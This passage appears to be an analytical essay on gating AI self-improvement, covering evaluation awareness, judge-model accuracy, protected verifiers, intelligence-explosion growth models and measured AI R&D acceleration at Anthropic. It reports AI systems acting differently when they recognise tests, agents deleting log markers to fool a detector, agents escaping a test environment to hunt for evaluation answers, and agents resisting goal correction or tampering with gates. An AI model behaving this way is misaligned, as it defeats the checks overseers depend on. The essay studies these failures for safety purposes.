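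Test recognition could do more damage in a self-improving system than in a single model, because the gate may select for it. Suppose two candidates would each misuse a password in 5% of real tasks. One behaves the same way in tests, so 200 tests expose about 10 misuses. The other recognises four tests out of five and behaves well in those, so 200 tests expose only about two. A gate that allows up to five misuses rejects the first candidate and accepts the second, although they are equally dangerous in use. Over many generations, this gate would tend to favour candidates that recognise tests, even if nobody intended it to.

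It is hard to say how much this matters today. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that the assessment gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more cautious than usual, or might not behave any differently in the ways that matter.

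Companies already rely partly on a looser form of the inductive argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and also on the company's experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report lists several limitations, including that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

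Reasoning from earlier models is induction in the everyday sense, like expecting a bridge to hold because it held yesterday. It is reasonable evidence, though not proof, when the new model closely resembles the old ones, which is why small steps help. Small steps do not rule out sudden change, as the customer service agent's collapse after one refund shows.

Designers can also supplement pre-release tests by giving a newly accepted version few permissions and widening its access gradually. They can roll it back if its behaviour in real work differs from its test results. This catches failures that appear early and do reversible harm, but it would miss a system that behaved well until it had enough access to do serious damage.

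### Whether the judge can keep up

Automatic tests work well for changes such as a better file editor. They are less useful for deciding whether a new training method will make later models safer, which might take months to find out. Someone has to judge the proposal before then, and if the loop is to run without people, that has to be an AI model.

Current models are poor at judging AI safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether a model can choose the better of two proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The standard error is about 5 points, so the best model was probably better than chance, but not by much.

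More capable models did not do better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. The same generation of models has produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so skill at problems with checkable answers evidently does not guarantee good judgment about research. The labels record experts' opinions, not how the research turned out. A model could therefore disagree with the experts and be right, but it would not be safe to put a model in charge of the gate on that assumption.

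The difference between 60% and 77% accuracy matters more over a chain of decisions. Suppose each right choice moves a research programme one step forward and each wrong choice moves it one step back. After 100 choices, the programme is on average 20 steps ahead if its judge is right 60% of the time, and 54 steps ahead if its judge is right 77% of the time. With a judge that is right half the time, it makes no progress on average, however many proposals the loop produces.

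Stricter instructions can change which errors a judge makes. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. Measured against expert judgments, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognised every sound proposal under a standard prompt but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were weak, this change would reduce the share of weak proposals among those accepted only from 49% to 37%.

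A loop can avoid some of this by turning judgments into tests. An agent that claims a training method reduces deception can try the method on a small model and measure the result. The judge then decides whether the measurement supports the claim, which is easier than predicting the result from a written plan. For now, people still have to decide which measurements matter and whether a result on a small model will hold for a larger one. Judging by the estimate of 77%, they seem to get many of those decisions wrong too.

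### Keeping the gate outside the loop

The inductive argument also requires the same standard at every generation. If the system can edit the test, an early change can lower the standard for every later generation. A protected verifier, which the system cannot edit, is meant to prevent this.

The marker experiment shows why a detector's records need as much protection as its code. The agents could not see or change the detector, but it relied on markers that their own code wrote into the log. If the sandbox had recorded each tool call instead, deleting the markers would have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest also giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

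Protection has to withstand deliberate attempts to get round it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Moving the answers to a different machine, or even a different organisation, is therefore not enough by itself. As agents get better at hacking, protection that held against earlier generations may fail.

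A fixed gate also goes out of date, as agents learn which cheats it misses and the proposals become harder for its judge to assess. The system is not allowed to change the gate, so people have to revise it between generations, based on recent failures. An AI model could draft the new tests, as long as people decide whether to adopt them and run the old tests alongside them for a while. The inductive argument then covers only the generations between two revisions, and people have to justify each revision separately.

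### Whether a system would protect its own goals

Some writers, including Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), have argued that an advanced system would keep its goals stable without a test at each generation. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goals. Changing those goals would probably serve them badly, because its future self would pursue something else. An agent that understands this has a reason to avoid changing its goals and to stop others from changing them.

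Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for some agents. They distinguish agents by how they value a future in which they have changed themselves. Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each bug it fixes and expects to fix 100. It could rewrite its goal so that it receives 1,000 points for doing nothing, after which it would stop work. These are invented numbers, but the three kinds of agent are theirs:

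| Agent | Goal it uses to value the future | What it expects to do after the rewrite | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it has by then | Nothing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Go on fixing bugs | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Nothing | 0 | 100 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent does not foresee that a new goal will alter its behaviour, so it has no preference and may make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent both foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

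"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's present goal. Like a Gödel machine, the realistic agent keeps even a badly chosen goal and has a reason to resist corrections. It may also have a reason to tamper with the gate, since if it expected the gate to approve a successor with different goals, it could protect its own by influencing the decision. Goal preservation therefore supports the inductive argument only if the first version's goals are good. If they are not, goal preservation increases the need for a protected verifier.

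The theorem also assumes an agent that calculates consequences perfectly and has an explicit utility function. Agents built on language models have neither property. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points after three rounds of taking notes. Refusing harmful requests may never have been one of the agent's goals in Omohundro's sense, but the result suggests that designers cannot count on today's systems to preserve the behaviour that people care about.

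### Using the loop to improve safety

A gate that only prevents decline can at best keep a system as safe as it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues propose more ambitiously that gated self-improvement could make each version safer than the last. They argue that a system that learns to write better code might also learn to add safeguards or make itself easier to understand, if its evaluation rewarded those things. The agent that reached 1.67 by honest means is a small example.

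Such a loop can easily find some useful changes. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and tested whether agents would refuse to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, but still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. An agent that edits its own prompts could plausibly find the instruction to assess safety first by itself, provided the gate measured refusals.

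The best evidence so far comes from an August 2026 Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

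If results like this extend to larger systems, the argument for gating would be strong. Safety work could speed up along with capability work, and a candidate that improved performance but not safety could wait until the safety work caught up. The agents could also look for flaws in the gate, which people could fix before a candidate exploited them.

The main limit is that these failures were already "well-characterized", as the title says. People had identified them and found ways to measure them, so the agents had a score to improve. The results on *TASTE* suggest that models are much worse at choosing what to work on when no score exists. A method that works on small models may also fail on a larger one that can recognise the test. Agents can also cheat on any safety score, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers. The positive case is therefore strong for failures that people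 already know how to measure, but much weaker for the unknown ones that worry critics most.

### The view that nobody should build fully autonomous loops

Some critics accept that gates help but still oppose running the process without people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that building fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main concern is that the process accelerates as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people do.

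Human review becomes less effective as the system speeds up, even if nobody formally removes it. If a system proposes 500 changes a day, a reviewer working an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. The reviewer could check a sample or let automatic tests decide most cases, but then the safety of the chain depends on the tests and judges whose failures are described above.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. He says attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor gains and no great creative leaps. Aguirre replies that the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

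Thickstun's history is a good reason not to treat every use of AI in AI development as an emergency. It answers Aguirre less well, because people supervised the work it describes and could stop it. A loop that validates and applies its own changes would have no human supervisor to step in if a check missed a problem. The evidence on cheating, test recognition and research judgment gives several reasons to expect that checks would sometimes miss problems.

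How worrying this is depends on what the system can do before someone intervenes. An autonomous loop that tunes a file editor inside a sandbox could waste computing time, while one that trains more capable successors and gives them access to outside networks could cause harm that rollback cannot undo. The case for requiring human approval seems strong in the second situation, but approval helps only if the reviewer has enough time to understand the change and the authority to refuse it.

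## How gates change the speed of growth

The worry that AI development could outpace its supervisors goes back to Good's 1965 argument that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity* includes it.

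A gate delays each round of self-improvement. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the process would run without it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

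1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other such systems.

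Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Nobody can easily improve human reproduction as a way of making intelligent beings, but a learning algorithm is software, which people can nearly always improve.

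The third premise, Good's step, depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

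Chalmers sees three kinds of obstacle. Returns may diminish, as in that example. The ability that grows may not bring other important abilities with it. Or systems may be able to build better successors but not do so, because of a disaster, a lack of resources, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He considers this last kind the most serious. A gate is an obstacle of this kind, because it restricts the use of the ability to build successors without removing the ability.

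### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that growth would then stay fast for long enough. He argues that sustained fast growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers offers little. Chalmers's main example is that Alan Turing had only modestly more design ability than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad raises two objections that seem right. First, this is a single observation from a time when easy discoveries were still available. Second, it concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

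Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns against extending growth curves. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Ord accepts that no such curve holds forever, but points out that a model can accurately describe a large rise before the model breaks down.

Thorstad's other objections give reasons to expect a slowdown:

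- *Ideas get harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- *Bottlenecks.* If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- *Physical limits.* The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
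- *Weak returns to computing power.* In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

The last objection depends on the scale of measurement. Ord notes that Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, are logarithmic. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But Chalmers's thesis also depends on the scale, and he concedes that it would fail on a logarithmic scale of intelligence.

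Even with bottlenecks, a tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into a year. Tom Davidson and a co-author make a broader argument of this kind in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

Harder problems slow growth only if research effort fails to keep up, so the objection that ideas get harder to find depends on how fast each grows. Thorstad cites the finding that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress would still have sped up if the chips had supplied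 the research effort themselves.

### The returns parameter

The usual growth model makes this comparison exact. Ord takes it from the economist Charles Jones:

Ȧ = k L^λ A^(1−β)

A is a measure of the technology. In recent papers it is usually software efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

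Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research, labour is L = C × A, where C is the computing power available, and the growth rate becomes

k C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the labour. That multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents:

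r = λ / β

If r is above 1, growth accelerates, even with no new hardware. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it slows. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, an endless series of doublings would fit into about eight years. Swapping the two exponents makes r about 0.67, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. (Ord himself uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

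The latest estimates of r are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

Those conditions are demanding. An essay from the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. The step L = C × A is also questionable because it assumes that doubling the copies of an AI is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. In the forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one of its writers gave the example of a talented engineer called Ava, whose copies could retrain and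 specialise, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to accept weaker candidates. A critic answered that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Both could be right if the first few copies are more useful than new hires and the thousandth is much less useful.

### Compute and other bottlenecks

AI researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Whether a shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for instance through better choices of what to test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra labour can make up for scarce computing power if σ is above 1, but largely cannot if it is below 1.

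The figures below come from applying their formula to an invented case in which labour and computing power start equally important, then labour grows while computing power stays fixed.

| Labour multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 | Just under 2 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

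Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second approach allows for ideas that work on small models but fail on large ones. But they had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

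Chan and colleagues still called the evidence mixed a year later. Knowing how well small experiments predict results at full scale would settle the question, and AI research might improve those predictions.

Besides experiments, Cunningham and colleagues count the computing power needed to run the AI researchers and to train new models. Too little for either use could slow the loop. Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues say some current runs last three months or more.

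Human labour can be a bottleneck for the same reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In this model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Approving a candidate at a gate could be one of those tasks, and designers might deliberately reserve it for people.

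### Adding a gate to the model

In a hypothetical example, each generation doubles an AI system's capability and takes half as long to build as the one before, and the first takes 12 months. The build times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months. Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern in 1985 with computers that design faster computers. This pattern is faster than the growth model strictly allows, because it requires that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find.

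Now add a gate that takes G months to test each candidate, and suppose for the moment that every candidate passes. The first n generations take

24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nG months

| Gate | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | No limit before month 24 |
| One month, fixed | 34 months | 44 months | One doubling a month |
| Six months, fixed | 84 months | 144 months | One doubling every six months |
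| One month at first, then halving | 26 months | 26 months | No limit before month 26 |
| Six months at first, then halving | 36 months | 36 months | No limit before month 36 |

A fixed gate barely slows growth at first. With a one-month gate, the first generation takes 13 months instead of 12. By the tenth, building takes less than a day and the gate takes up nearly all of the generation's time. Growth then settles into an ordinary exponential.

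Ord proves a general version of this result. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if the time for each trip round the loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A minimum time per trip rules out a singularity, however large the gains from each trip. Ord was not writing about gates, but expects a minimum anyway because some steps in AI development will always take time.

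Safety depends on the length of the gate. A one-second gate would rule out a singularity but still allow 86,400 doublings a day until some other limit intervened. Even the one-month gate eventually allows a 4,096-fold rise in a year, compared with a fourfold rise for the six-month gate.

If designers automate the gate and it speeds up as much as building does, the explosion still happens, but a few months later. If they automate only part of the gate, the slower steps still limit growth. For example, if a 30-day gate consists of 27 days of automatic tests and three days of human review, making the tests instantaneous still limits growth to about ten doublings a month. Tests that have to observe the outside world also set a minimum length for the gate, because measuring how customers behave over a month takes at least a month.

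Developers could avoid some of the delay by building the next generation while the gate is still testing the current candidate and discarding both if the candidate fails. That may be reasonable for a performance gate, but with a safety gate, a system would be designing its successor before it had passed the safety test.

### Rejected candidates and the cost of evidence

Real gates reject some candidates, and each rejection delays the next generation. Suppose one candidate in four passes and the system builds and tests them one at a time. Each accepted generation then takes four attempts on average, so ten doublings with the one-month gate take about 136 months, up from 34 if every candidate passes. If computing power is plentiful, the system can build several candidates at once and lose less time.

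A constant rate of rejection would not stop an explosion by itself. If one candidate in four passed and testing caused no delay, the infinite series of doublings would take 96 months on average instead of 24. But if acceptable candidates become rarer, so that the chance of passing halves with every generation, the decline exactly cancels the faster building, and each doubling takes 12 months on average.

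Evidence also gets harder to obtain, for two reasons. The first is the error budget. Under the schedule used earlier for the Statistical Gödel Machine, the tenth attempt needs about 1.6 times as many tests as the first. If testing capacity stays fixed and the first gate takes a month, ten doublings take about 38 months instead of 34, so the error budget alone adds fairly little time.

Shrinking gains slow growth much more, because halving the gain quadruples the number of tests needed. Suppose each doubling of capability raises the test score by 10% less than the last one did, perhaps because the score is nearing its maximum. Ten gates then take about 31 months instead of 10, even without an error budget, and each gate takes about 23% longer than the one before. Growth eventually becomes slower than exponential. More chips would shorten the tests, but they might have to be taken from research.

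### When a gate speeds growth up

All this assumes that the ungated system makes no mistakes. If some changes do harm, a gate can save more time than it takes. ELITE, for instance, finished below its starting scores when its designers removed the checks.

Another invented model shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Each change either doubles capability or halves it. Without a gate, the system keeps every change. A perfect gate keeps only the good ones. If a share p of changes is good, the ungated system gains 2p − 1 doublings per attempt on average, and the gated system gains p. The gate makes growth faster as long as

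gate time / build time < (1 − p) / (2p − 1)

| Share of changes that help | Doublings per attempt, no gate | Doublings per attempt, gate | Longest gate that saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 4.5 times the build time |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2 times |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 | Half |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | One-eighth |

If half or fewer of the changes are good, an ungated system makes no progress or gets worse, and any gate helps. The gate saves less time as systems get better at proposing changes and as building gets faster. If 75% of changes are good, a one-month gate saves time only while building takes more than two months, which in the halving example covers the first three generations.

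Performance gates should therefore speed up self-improvement early on and slow it down later. Real systems are more complicated, because people notice and reverse some bad changes without a formal gate, and real gates reject some good candidates. That may be why TRUST finished only slightly ahead of a greedy gate that made far more errors.

A safety gate may be worth having even when it saves no time. Chan and colleagues point out that a fast explosion would speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. Months spent at the gate give slow defences time to catch up, if people use that time.

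### Large steps or small ones

A fixed delay for each candidate encourages developers to put more improvements into each one. Twelve improvements of 6% double a system's capability. With a one-month gate, testing them one after another takes a year, while testing them together as a single candidate takes a month.

Small gains also take more tests to confirm than large ones. If a candidate's 12-point gain on a test is split into 12 changes that gain one point each, reaching the same confidence takes 144 times as many tests per change, or 1,728 times as many in total.

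Combining changes also has drawbacks. If each of the 12 has a 95% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are is only 54%, and one bad change can cause the other 11 to be rejected. A performance gate may also miss a harmful change if the gains from the others outweigh the harm. Large steps also weaken the main safety argument for gating, which relies on each version closely resembling one that people already understand. Ord adds that with bigger jumps between releases, society loses the chance to learn from the problems that moderately powerful systems cause.

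One solution is to tie the delay to the amount of progress instead of the number of candidates. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Under a rule of one month per doubling, developers would gain no time by combining changes, and could choose the step size that is easiest to check. Measuring progress is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as a doubling, and Ord's point about Elo ratings shows how much that depends on the scale.

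### Competitors without gates

A developer that uses a gate may lose to one that does not. In the halving example, suppose two companies start together and only one has a one-month gate. After 21 months, the ungated company has completed three doublings and the gated company two. Less than three months later, the ungated company has completed seven, and the gated company still has two. The gated company is only slightly behind for most of the race and then falls far behind, so the pressure to abandon the gate would be greatest when the systems were becoming most powerful.

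Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chalmers had warned that financial, intellectual or military competition could lead developers to ignore safety constraints. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Chan and colleagues worry that a state that fears falling behind might threaten or attack the leader before the lead becomes decisive.

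The strength of this pressure depends on how short building can get. Suppose training and experiments never take less than three months per generation. The ungated company then doubles its capability every three months, and the company with a one-month gate doubles its capability every four. After two years, the first has made eight doublings and the second six. An eight-month head start would have been enough to make up the difference. If building shrinks to days, no realistic head start is enough. The dispute over bottlenecks is therefore also about how far a gate would set a company back in a race.

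A gate is also less of a competitive disadvantage when rivals have one too, and none at all if every developer faces the same delay. But each developer has to trust that the others comply, which would be hard to check at present. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without anyone outside knowing.

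## Gates at AI companies: measured acceleration, thresholds and proposed laws

A company that uses each AI model to help build the next one runs a slower version of the same loop. A generation takes months instead of hours, and the candidate is a whole new model. The gate is the people who decide whether to train the model, use it internally and release it. How well this gate works depends on how fast the loop is speeding up and on what would make them refuse.

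Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

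In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it. It also urges Anthropic to say so if it does not consider the survey very meaningful.

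Anthropic also tests each new model directly by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would gain much less.

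Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, the model would choose better in about 42% of them, so people would still be the better judges overall.

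### Human review as a bottleneck

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, because engineers can now produce code faster than their colleagues can check it. If an engineer used to spend half an hour a day reviewing other people's changes, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take four hours. Eventually the company has to hire more reviewers, slow down, check less carefully or automate the checking.

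Anthropic has begun to automate code review. A Claude model now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real improvement, because the company's engineers had missed those bugs.

A reviewer that catches a third of incidents falls far short of offsetting the growth in code. If bugs per line stayed the same, eight times as much code would turn 30 incidents into 240, and catching a third would leave 160. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, and judging this gate requires knowing how many good changes it would have blocked. People wrote the code in the test, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at catching mistakes in code by Claude because the two could share blind spots. Accidental bugs are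 also easier to find than sabotage that a capable model has tried to hide.

### METR's measurement of the acceleration

The most thorough outside check on Anthropic's loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

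The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
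| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The figure is lower when METR includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

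METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase over the old rate, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

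People still do much of the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though some researchers saw early signs that it might soon. The measured loop therefore involves both a company's staff and its models, which fits the broad definition of recursive self-improvement but not the narrow one that excludes people.

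Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains why outsiders could have missed the acceleration. The public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and no lasting increase in speed. That reading is much harder to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

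### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs. But the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

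Bot Mutiny also reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize such decisions could affect its future access to companies. An outside evaluator that depends on a company's permission for access is in a weak position to act as a gate, however careful its staff are.

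### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress must have required a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

She first divides progress into more training compute and better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two years, the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times. To fit that into one year while compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth at the old rate. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress.

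Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the progress takes 3² = 9 times the labour. The same calculation gives very different answers across METR's range of estimates:

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
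| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the causes and estimates 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra's figure could easily be 3 or 20.

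Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better models that speed up research again. She presents this as a reason to expect shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on the bottlenecks discussed in the previous section. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important evidence, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, so outsiders cannot check the step the extrapolation depends on most.

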